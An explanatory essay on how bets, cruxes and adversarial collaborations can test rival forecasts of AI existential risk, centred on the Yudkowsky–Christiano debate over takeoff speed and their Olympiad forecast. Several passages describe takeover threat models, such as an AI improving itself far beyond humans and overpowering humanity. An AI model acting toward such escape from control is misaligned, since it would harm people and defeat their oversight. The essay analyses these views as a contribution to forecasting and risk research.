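# Bets, Cruxes and Adversarial Collaborations as Tests of Rival Views on AI Risk

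## What does it mean to agree in advance on evidence about AI risk?

Forecasters, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Some think the probability of such a catastrophe this century is substantial, say 20%, while others think it is very low, say 1% or less. A 2023 study that brought the two camps together called them the "concerned" and the "skeptics".

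Members of both camps have looked for near-term events on which their forecasts differ, and have tried to write those forecasts down before anyone knows the outcome. They have used bets, forecasting tournaments and joint studies between opponents. If the method works, a few years of ordinary events can provide evidence against one side long before the century ends.

People concerned about AI risk usually argue that developers will build systems more capable than humans before they know how to control those systems' goals. Skeptics usually doubt one or more steps in this argument. They may think such systems are a long way off, that the systems will not have dangerous goals, or that governments and firms would notice trouble and respond in time.

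Either position is hard to test because the claim concerns this century, while the evidence comes in year by year. Suppose a new AI model writes software better than most engineers do, and no disaster follows. A concerned observer can see this as a worrying ability that arrived early, while a skeptic can see it as one more powerful system used without catastrophe. Neither is cheating, because neither said beforehand what the event would mean.

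### Cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning workshops, did much to popularize the word in these debates. In the technique CFAR describes as "double crux", two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B on which they also disagree. They choose B so that the believer would give up A if B turned out false, and the doubter would accept A if B turned out true.

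CFAR's example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One person might favour uniforms because he thinks they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If the other opposes uniforms because she thinks they don't, the two have found a double crux. They still disagree, but they now agree on what to investigate. CFAR counts this as progress in itself, since both now believe that the case for uniforms depends on whether they have this effect.

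The first step is to operationalize the disagreement by turning a loose claim into a question with a date, a measure and a rule for deciding the answer. Some disagreements end here, because the two people meant different things by the same words. CFAR then has each person list their own cruxes before hearing the other's, compare the lists, and imagine the answer going each way to check that it would change their mind.

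CFAR suggests existential risk as one subject where the technique might help, though *Double Crux*, Sabien's version in the CFAR handbook, marks the material as preliminary. CFAR also grants that a person may have no single crux, and may instead hold something like eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough to sustain the view. This describes many people's views on AI fairly well. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% will also rarely drop to zero on one piece of news, but might drop to 15%. For beliefs held as probabilities, being a crux is therefore a matter of degree, which researchers have since devised formulas to measure.

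### How far an observation can separate two views

Suppose a concerned forecaster gives some event a 60% chance of happening by a fixed date, and a skeptic gives it 20%. Whether the event happens is a discriminating observation because their probabilities for it clearly differ, so the outcome favours one view over the other. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so, and is the probability one of them gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it.

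If the event happens, the ratio is 0.60/0.20 = 3 in favour of the concerned view. If it does not, the concerned view gave that outcome 40% and the skeptical view gave it 80%, so the ratio is 0.40/0.80, or 2 to 1 for the skeptic. Bayes' rule gives the new odds on the two views:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An undecided observer starts at even odds. If the event happens, she should move to 3 to 1 in favor of the concerned view, or 75%. If it does not, she should move to 1 to 2, or about 33%. The event moves her further than its absence does because she expected it less, giving it a 40% chance, the average of the two forecasts.

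Someone who had already taken a side would change their estimate less. An observer who gave the concerned view only a 5% chance of being right would raise that to about 14% if the event happened. That is the correct response to the evidence, but the other camp may see it as stubbornness.

The same arithmetic shows why waiting is a poor test. If one view puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 20% and another puts it at 1%, the first implies an 80% chance that humanity reaches 2100 unharmed and the second implies a 99% chance. The ratio of those chances is about 0.81, so if humanity does reach 2100 unharmed, an observer who began at even odds between the two views would still give the first about 45%.

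So the useful events are ones on which the two camps disagree much more than they do about survival itself. But the ratio compares only the two sides' predictions about this one event. If the skeptic's 20% had little to do with her reasons for doubting catastrophe, an observer learns from a surprise that she misjudged the event, but learns almost nothing about the larger question.

### What a bet adds

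Betting on a probability puts money at risk, which merely stating it does not. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the event above happens. The concerned forecaster should value it at $60 and the skeptic at $20. If she buys it from him for $40, each expects to gain $20. Any price between $20 and $60 looks favourable to both, so when two people announce such numbers and then do not bet, their decision needs explaining.

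When two people disagree about a probability but won't bet on it, they may not have meant the numbers they gave, or may at least be unwilling to act on them. But they may also have innocent reasons to refuse. People dislike risk, and may want better odds before staking money they would miss. Each may also suspect that the other is eager to bet because they have private information.

A long delay can make a bet worse than a savings account for both people. Suppose the event is ten years off, both people set their stakes aside now, and a savings account pays 5% a year. Her $40 would grow to about $65 in the bank, more than the $60 she expects from the ticket. The $60 he sets aside to cover the rest of the payout would grow to about $98, more than the $80 he expects from the bet. Both should prefer the bank. No other price would make the bet attractive to both, since she would now need to pay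 less than about $37 and he would need to receive more than about $51.

They could avoid this by putting down no money until the end, but then each must trust the other to pay in ten years. They must also trust the wording, because a forecaster may be confident about the event she has in mind but much less confident that the written question captures it. The longer the wait, the more chances there are for a technicality to decide the bet.

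A completed bet shows that two people disagree, but not by how much. If a contract that pays $100 if an event happens sells for $40, the sale implies that the buyer puts the event's probability above 40% and the seller puts it below, leaving aside any pleasure they take in betting.

### Adversarial collaboration

A bet settles who pays, but it doesn't oblige the loser to change their mind. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman describes learning this from experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. The two disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman would design an experiment, get Treisman to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and run it. The result would come out as he had predicted, but within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she finally designed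 a test of his view and he lost, he too found a plausible reason why the result fitted his theory.

Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit" and did not attribute it to dishonesty. Before the result, a theorist reasons forward from her theory and struggles to find the small extra assumption that would reconcile it with an outcome she does not expect, so it is easier to concede provisionally that such an outcome would count against it. Once the result is in, she can reason backward from it and find that assumption easily. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to settle the AI dispute with agreed observations, because two people who trusted each other agreed on the test, ran it, and still disagreed.

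Kahneman's response was adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree in advance on the method and on what results would count for each side. Latham and Locke had done something similar in 1988, though Kahneman did not know of their work. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* sets out the usual four steps: the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whichever side they support.

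Kahneman's own rules grew out of a tense project with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, for which they needed an arbiter they both trusted. The arbiter recorded each side's predictions. Both sides accepted in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and each could propose one further experiment, which allowed for hindsight but limited it. All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations gave messy results, and both sides had made wrong predictions. He came to think this was a good outcome, because theorists left to themselves choose experiments that are likely to favour them.

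Two psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, have since done much to promote the method. Tetlock, best known for his research on forecasting, also worked on the 2023 study of AI risk. Both contributed to *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether conservatives, political extremists or neither are more rigid in their beliefs. The adversaries listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, rated each one independently, and discarded any that even one of them thought flawed. This left one measure, how far people update their beliefs when they see evidence. A moderator who had no part in designing the study, and had led no publication supporting any of the three positions, ran all the analyses.

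The adversaries did not agree in advance on how large an effect would have to be to matter, and the effects turned out to be very small. Conservatives and extremists were each slightly more rigid on some measures, so most of the participants could cite some result in their favor. Opponents can agree on the measure and the analysis and still disagree about what the results show.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because everyone in it came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, and the answers are self-reports. Even so, 27 of the 29 were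 willing to take part in another, and most rated the result above their other work.

### A precedent from the science of consciousness

The largest recent example is from neuroscience, where the Cogitate Consortium set out to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when networks across the brain, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front, broadcast the information widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the theory's proponents locate that network mainly towards the back of the cortex.

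Proponents of both theories worked with neutral researchers to fix the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the protocol in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity by one of three methods. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

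| What the test examined | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds the content of experience | Prefrontal cortex has a necessary role | Mostly at the back; the front adds nothing | Both regions carried the category of the image; evidence for its orientation was robust only at the back |
| How an experience lasts | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | Some sustained activity at the back; no prefrontal burst at the end |
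| Which areas synchronize | Brief links between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | Sustained links within the back of the cortex | The agreed measure supported neither |

The missing burst was the strongest evidence against workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although many responded when the image first appeared, so weak equipment is an unlikely explanation. The missing synchronization counted most against integrated information theory, but that result is easier to question because few electrodes were in the early visual areas. A different measure of connectivity did find links to the prefrontal cortex at about the time workspace theory predicted, but the team had classed that analysis as exploratory.

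Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. "Both theories are incomplete," Ferrante told The New York Times (2025). The proponents of integrated information theory took the results as support for their overall claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They counted two predictions as successes and accepted that the third had failed. The agreed plan had marked one of the two successful predictions, on where the brain holds content, as non-critical for their theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace theorists published their own reading of the same data.

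Disagreement continued in the wider field too. Critics of integrated information theory issued an open letter against it. Scientific American reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who took part in the collaboration, thinks the Cogitate results prompted the letter, but his colleague Anil Seth disagrees. Lucia Melloni, one of the consortium's leaders, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the proponents did not need to change their minds. She sees science as a process in which it matters that people can change their minds over time. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test of the same two theories in mice and non-human primates.

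The theories survived partly because of what the experiment could test. Each has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a proposal about where in the brain that core operates, which is easier to test. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged beforehand, a theorist can revise the proposal about location and keep the core. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from another adversarial collaboration, describes a related problem. When every theory must make a prediction about the same experiment, the experiment may address a question that is peripheral to some of them, and the proponents may have little confidence in their predictions.

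The AI dispute has the same structure, but it is harder to settle because nobody can run the decisive experiment. Both camps can forecast what AI systems will do in the next two or three years. They disagree most about what much more capable systems would do and whether people could stop them. A skeptic whose forecast about next year's systems turns out wrong can revise her view of how fast the technology is moving and keep her view of where it leads.

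## Why did Yudkowsky and Christiano struggle to find a bet, and what did the one they found show?

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano spent several days in an online chat looking for something about AI that they could bet on. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and is one of the best-known people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who also works on preventing an AI catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI forecasting at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined in and often restated each man's view for the other. The three later published the transcripts.

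Yudkowsky and Christiano are both concerned about AI risk, but they disagreed about how abrupt takeoff will be, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They knew the field, thought in probabilities and had read each other's work, so they were as well placed as anyone to find an observation that could test their views against each other. They found one after the September talks and a written exchange in November.

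### The dispute over takeoff

Christiano expects AI to develop much as other technologies have. The first versions are poor, investment improves them in small steps, and their economic effects grow along the way. He therefore expects weaker AI to be earning a great deal of money and speeding up economic growth before any AI could overpower humanity. He compared AI to computers, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons, which Christiano saw as the most extreme plausible comparison.

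Yudkowsky expects AI systems to lack something essential and depend on people to make progress until one crosses a threshold and can improve itself very fast. He argued that having 95% of the technology to build an artificial bacterium would not give you even 10% of the bacterium's effect on the world, and that a car that drives itself in 99% of situations is worth almost nothing economically for the same reason. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI out of industries such as housing and medicine, so world output might hardly change until a system arrives that can bypass the human economy.

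They stated their difference most clearly when discussing "foom", their nickname for an AI improving itself to vast superiority without human help. Christiano considered how long each AI system would need to do this. He expected this time to fall steadily, perhaps halving every year, so a system that needed two years would appear well before one that needed two hours, and people would have years of notice. Yudkowsky doubted that the early part of this curve exists. He thought GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, would never be able to do this even with about a billion times longer to think. As Cotra put it, Yudkowsky expects the time needed to drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expects it to drop to something long and then keep falling.

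But Yudkowsky also allowed for longer than two hours. Cotra recalled him saying that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take a couple of years, which is about what Christiano expects. Yudkowsky's forecast covered a wide range of outcomes, including some that Christiano expected, so it was hard to find an event that Yudkowsky would call unlikely and Christiano would call likely.

Historical examples didn't help much either. Yudkowsky's favourite was the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903, which flew when earlier machines had not. He doubted that anyone could have foreseen it by studying trends in the travel industry. Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that the first flight did not change the travel industry, and that doing so took decades of further investment. Christiano's trends concern things that many people are working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile,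 and in 1903 hardly anyone was working on flight. In his view, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight in systems such as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and has been in the long period of investment since then.

### Should AlphaGo have surprised Christiano?

Yudkowsky thought recent events already counted against Christiano. His main example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He said people could now explain how predictable the victory was, but he did not remember the field predicting it a year earlier. He asked whether Christiano had predicted it on record, and Christiano went to search his old comments.

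Christiano also tried to measure the surprise. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's figures, a later version of its system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took roughly five, which put the system about 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano put the lead at seven to nine years and then, on reflection, at about ten, according to Christiano and colleagues. His estimate at the start of the discussion was closer to five.

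Christiano conceded that the jump in Go was large, but he did not think it was strong evidence against his view. Few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind did, and he expects big jumps in neglected fields. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen, in hindsight, a measure that made past progress look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014.

How surprising AlphaGo's success was depends partly on the date of the forecasts it is compared with. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that, at the existing rate of progress, programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took only two years. Yudkowsky also remembered skilled forecasters giving AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee, but he seems to have misremembered. On the eve of the match, after DeepMind had announced a win over the European champion, two forecasting platforms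 gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how to judge a written forecast from 1988. The roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough of it to match a human mind before 2010, and that a $1,000 home machine would by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had been right about computers but wrong about AI, because he had ignored the need for better algorithms. Christiano read Moravec as forecasting human-level AI for about 2030. He said that if it arrived as soon as Yudkowsky expected, Moravec would be one of the most accurate forecasters of his day.

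Yudkowsky and Christiano could each fit a known result to his own theory, but neither could show that he would have predicted it. Christiano wanted forecasts about the future for this reason. Kahneman had the same trouble with his wife's experiments.

### The search for a question

Christiano had a standing offer to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, with Yudkowsky choosing the question. He said he made it largely because he was frustrated at hearing that people who think as he does keep getting surprised by reality. In a second transcript, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky go through one possible bet after another.

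Cotra first suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on how many of a basket of performance measures would rise above their trend over the next two or three years as developers built larger models. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because both men would look up the trend before answering and then claim it as their own prediction. He also thought that because researchers aim at whatever a benchmark measures, its scores can stay on trend even when they no longer reflect the ability that matters. He would rather have bet on whether a system seems intelligent to people, but he thought that would be much harder to measure.

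Yudkowsky asked instead for a question on which Christiano would bet against superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records in past forecasting tournaments. He thought Christiano's view was narrow enough that it should produce some bold predictions superforecasters would not make. Christiano thought his own view was ordinary. He was happy to take a side on any question the superforecasters had answered, but he had no list of such questions, and Yudkowsky would not promise to take the other side.

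Yudkowsky then offered some events that would make him think he was living in Christiano's world. A company spending $50 billion on a single model would move him slightly toward that view, and one spending $10 trillion would move him much further. Fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year would also count. He noted that Christiano's view did not imply any of this would happen soon. Without a deadline, such a bet could only be settled in Christiano's favor.

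They also looked for a bet on economic growth. Yudkowsky asked what Christiano thought could not happen before world output had doubled within four years. Christiano answered, roughly, anything that would double it within one year. Yudkowsky called this "overly valid", meaning it followed so directly from Christiano's premises that it gave them nothing to test. He wanted an event that Christiano's view allowed but gave no special reason to expect.

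His own suggestion was to bet on whether a computer would prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, before AI had greatly accelerated the economy. Such a proof would make little money, so Christiano's view gave no particular reason to expect it at any given stage. Christiano gave a one in three chance that the proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Those numbers would have made an excellent bet. If Yudkowsky had said 90%, a proof coming first would have favoured his view by 2.7 to 1, and growth coming first would have favoured Christiano's by almost 7 to 1.

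The gap between their views shrank as soon as they examined it. Yudkowsky was confident only that AI would not bring rapid growth before the world ended. He gave the proof a 65% chance of coming before the world ended if AI took a relatively long time, and 40% if it took about five years, because the people able to produce it might never get round to it. Christiano's estimate was one in three, so a proof would have favoured Yudkowsky's view by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could judge whether growth was "driven by AI". About two days later, Christiano decided that an early proof would not surprise him much, since 7% growth comes fairly late in the scenario he expects.

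There was a further problem with this bet. If Yudkowsky was right, the likeliest way for the growth not to happen was for everyone to be dead, and he could not collect. (His bet with the economist Bryan Caplan dealt with this by having Caplan pay first.)

The most promising idea for a bet concerned sudden improvements in algorithms. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky thought he would very probably win such a bet, and asked about the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Christiano doubted that it would qualify, but then checked the original paper and found that transformers had matched older translation systems with about a hundredth of the computing for English to German and about a tenth for English to French.

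Christiano accepted this as evidence against his view, but he thought such wins were getting smaller as more people entered the field. He estimated that the advantage one small team could gain in machine translation was already below a factor of ten and falling. For the tasks that would transform the economy, he expected it to be below a factor of two by the time they mattered. He said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI group at translation the next year with a tenth of the computing. Yudkowsky did expect more wins as big as the transformer, so they had found a real disagreement about the near future.

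They tested the idea on an imaginary case in which DeepMind releases a translation program in 2023 that is almost as good as a human, and a graph shows it overtaking the previous best system using a twelfth of the training compute. Christiano would want to know how good Google's own translator was by then, and whether the market for the new program was large compared with the cost of the research. Yudkowsky doubted that any company would publish such a comparison for an expensive model. Christiano also predicted that no measure people were already tracking would jump. He expected that Yudkowsky would then point to some new application nobody had thought to measure, and that he himself would reply that it wasn't worth much.

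They agreed to return to it, and the conversation ended without a bet.

### Does a view owe near-term predictions?

Christiano thought that anyone who calls a way of reasoning worthless should be able to name a forecast it would get wrong. He said that if two people agree about everything that will happen before the end and disagree only about the end, their positions are symmetrical, and neither can claim that events have been proving him right.

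The likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that two views gave an event, supports him. When those probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the outcome leaves the odds between the views unchanged. So near-term events give no reason to favor a view that never predicts them better than its rival does, however impressive its explanations sound afterwards.

Yudkowsky answered that his view permits many near-term events without requiring any of them. For example, he thought proving the Riemann Hypothesis should be easier than building an AI that matches humans at everything, so the ability to prove it ought to come first, but he could not say whether anyone would use that ability. One can know where a process ends without knowing its path, just as a doctor may be sure that a disease is fatal if untreated without knowing which symptom will come next.

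This is right, but the doctor is confident because she has seen other patients, and nobody has seen another takeoff. Yudkowsky argued against Christiano that smooth trends in computing are little help in predicting when dangerous abilities will appear, because we have not watched takeoffs on other planets. That lack of precedent also weakens his own confidence about the ending, so he needs some other reason for it. The one he gave most often was human evolution. Our ancestors had little effect on the world for a very long time, and then quite suddenly had an enormous effect. Christiano read the evolutionary record differently, so this did not settle their disagreement.

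In the written exchange, Christiano also described how to test a forecaster who expects surprises but doesn't say where they will come. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five independent trends a 20% chance of breaking in some startling way, and Christiano gives each 5%. Each trend that holds favours Christiano by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19 to 1. If all five hold, the ratios multiply to about 2.4 to 1 in his favour. If one breaks, the overall result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and if two break, by more than 9 to 1.

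Yudkowsky partly accepted this. Christiano and colleagues record him saying that he must put at least a little less probability than Christiano on business as usual. He did not say how much less, so nobody can work out how much each quiet year should count against his view. But he fairly complained that Christiano's firmest predictions applied to a time when AI was already big business. In 2021 the AI laboratories were nowhere near paying for themselves, so Christiano's view was also hard to refute for the moment.

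An observer who accepts Christiano's argument should not move toward Yudkowsky's view because of AlphaGo, since neither man gave it a probability in advance. By the same rule, she should not move toward Christiano's view just because trends have continued. Her odds should still rest on the arguments, and will depend on whether she thinks AI is more like other technologies or more like the evolution of humans.

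If she also accepts Yudkowsky's argument, a few smooth years should not reassure her much, because the years before an abrupt takeoff might look just as smooth. Her view would then be consistent, but she would be slow to find out if it were wrong, and if it were right, the evidence might arrive too late to use. Yudkowsky did not like this either. He wanted a question that could prove him right while there were still "a year or two left on the timeline".

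### The Olympiad forecast

In November 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano what theorem-proving software should be unable to do in the next five years. His answer was the IMO Grand Challenge, an open challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano put the chance at about 1% by 2024 and below 4% by the end of 2025. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were giving about 8% at the time. Yudkowsky thought that was too low and doubled it to get his own estimate of "at least 16%".

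Christiano then looked through ten years of past papers and saw that he had been too confident. In some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and a program might be given an easy set. He raised his estimate to 8%. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, a forecast closer to what he had meant.

Christiano set out the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022 and said how he would react to each result. He named credibility as the stake. To avoid arguing over which problem was hardest, he decided in advance that it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Otherwise it would be problem 6. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem, so the two could compare only their forecasts for a gold medal.

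There was also a public market on the question, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where people trade with play money. Before the 2025 contest Christiano posted a detailed list of conditions there:

- The developers had to finish the system before the contest and leave it alone once they had seen the problems.
- It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, as human contestants do.
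- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but it had to submit a single proof for each problem.
- Only fully correct solutions counted, and there had to be enough of them for a gold medal.
- Companies could grade their own work, as long as their conclusion looked defensible.

More than three years after the two stated their forecasts, Christiano also had to explain the deadline, because they were still not predicting quite the same event. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

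If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. An observer who started at even odds would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold and to 48% without one. Since both men thought a gold medal unlikely, they expected to learn very little.

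In July 2024 DeepMind announced a silver-medal result. Christiano had said beforehand that silver would not count, and the system had taken far longer than the contest allows on some problems. It solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule because problem 3 was combinatorics that year and problem 6 was algebra.

A year later, in July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold level with 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five fully correct solutions. According to the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-level result within days. The Manifold market had stood at 45% that month and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Its rules allowed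 it to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky won the bet when Christiano acknowledged this.

Neither system solved problem 6, which was a combinatorics problem and therefore the hardest under the rule. So the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen, but this gave him no advantage over Yudkowsky, who had made no forecast for it.

### What the medals showed

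Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, so he was treating a gold medal as about one bit of evidence on each question.

Christiano had also said the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. It would not test trend extrapolation, he added, since there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. And because theorem proving is not worth much money, the result would provide little evidence about how much companies invest in valuable kinds of AI before the end. These are most of the questions he and Yudkowsky had argued about in September. Christiano said his view allows for big jumps in neglected fields, and he had said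 the same about AlphaGo. His plan to raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff therefore looks generous toward Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano explained his mistake on Manifold in 2025, before the contest. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task because he knew the subject well from having competed in the Olympiad. Yudkowsky had also been free to pick whichever of Christiano's forecasts looked most wrong. But Christiano did not blame the whole error on this. Public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected, which means he had given progress that fast only about a one in ten chance.

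He had also expected any winner to be a more traditional theorem prover that solved the mechanical problems in a lucky year, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. He considered the 2024 result a fairly good match for that expectation, but OpenAI's 2025 winner was a language model.

Yudkowsky had said that fast progress on the Olympiad would support his view and huge economic growth would support Christiano's, and called these two signs a "pretty bare portfolio". When the forecasts went up in 2022, he stressed that he had earlier named several events that would count for Christiano, including $10 trillion training runs and programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano replied that he didn't expect to see many such programmers, and that spending on that scale would come only after humanity had faced the danger from AI. Yudkowsky had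 partly misjudged what Christiano expected.

Other readers doubted that a win should count for as much as one bit of evidence. One argued in 2022 that an observer should multiply Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 rather than 2, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed. He said the forecasts compared a few hours of thought by each man, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved his original statement that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight as an expert to a footnote and added a warning.

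Another reader thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16%. This is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's claim to credit, because if many researchers who do not expect an abrupt takeoff would have made the same forecast, or a bolder one, its success does not specifically support the view that takeoff will be abrupt. Christiano had been uneasy about this from the start and wished Yudkowsky had made the unusual prediction instead. The two had looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

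After the market resolved, one reader admitted he had lost track of what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. He thought people had come to treat a late arrival of powerful AI and a smooth takeoff as one position because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The medals are much better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about how smooth the takeoff will be. They came early, which suggests that powerful AI may come early too. But between 2022 and 2025 AI went from solving a couple of Olympiad problems to silver and then gold, which either man could see as fitting his own account of progress.

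They are even weaker evidence about catastrophe. Winning a medal shows that a system can do hard mathematics, but not what goals a more capable system would have or whether people could control it. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that his reasons for worrying about AI were almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff, although a fast takeoff would make advance preparation more useful. Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano on smooth progress, thought catastrophe was more likely than Christiano did.

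## What other bets have been made, and can anyone bet on catastrophe itself?

Yudkowsky and Christiano took months to find one forecast to compare, and they staked only their credibility on it. Others have agreed on a question within days and bet money on it. Most of these bets concern how soon AI will pass some test of ability or transform the economy. A few concern the end of the world and need unusual terms, because anyone who correctly predicts it will not be alive to collect.

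### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong claimed there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, thought this much too high. They replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They named seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI developers would reach no more than one of them by a deadline:

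- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- correct first attempts at more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under Christiano's rules
- a single training run that used more than 10^30 arithmetical operations or cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices
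- a robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher and stacks the dishes, almost as fast as a person and without breaking any
- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and a user called Tomás B. accepted, with each side staking $500. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, they wanted odds of 3 to 1 in their favour. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted, staking $1,500 against their $500. This made sense only if he thought there was more than a 75% chance that at least two milestones would be met by 2030.

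Barnett and Besiroglu worked hard on the wording. For the robot, they ruled out pre-programmed movements, set a maximum error rate of 1%, took the human pace from a published time study of dishwashing, and planned to settle disputes by emailing the engineers. Readers still found gaps. One asked why only Tesla's cars counted, and another imagined a huge, padded machine that could put dishes away with almost no intelligence, using an electromagnet for the cutlery. When Britain announced a £900 million supercomputer in March 2023, a reader thought the billion-dollar milestone was about to be met, and Barnett explained that it referred to the cost of one training run.

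A package of milestones protects both sides from a freak result on any single one, but it makes the odds harder to judge. Suppose someone gives each of the seven milestones an independent 25% chance of coming true. The chance that at least two come true is then about 56%, so this person should bet against Barnett and Besiroglu at even odds, despite thinking that each milestone will probably fail. If all seven depend on the same underlying progress and come true or fail together, the chance is only 25%. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the easiest two milestones and on how far progress in one area brings progress in the others.

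Barnett soon decided that most of the milestones were far too easy. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult test, and looked at the problems himself only after Google's Minerva model scored over 50% in June 2022. He then found that many were routine. He said he had learned that the test was easy, not that language models were good at mathematics. A reader replied that existing models must then have been more capable than Barnett had realized, and offered to bet again on a harder test, but Barnett declined.

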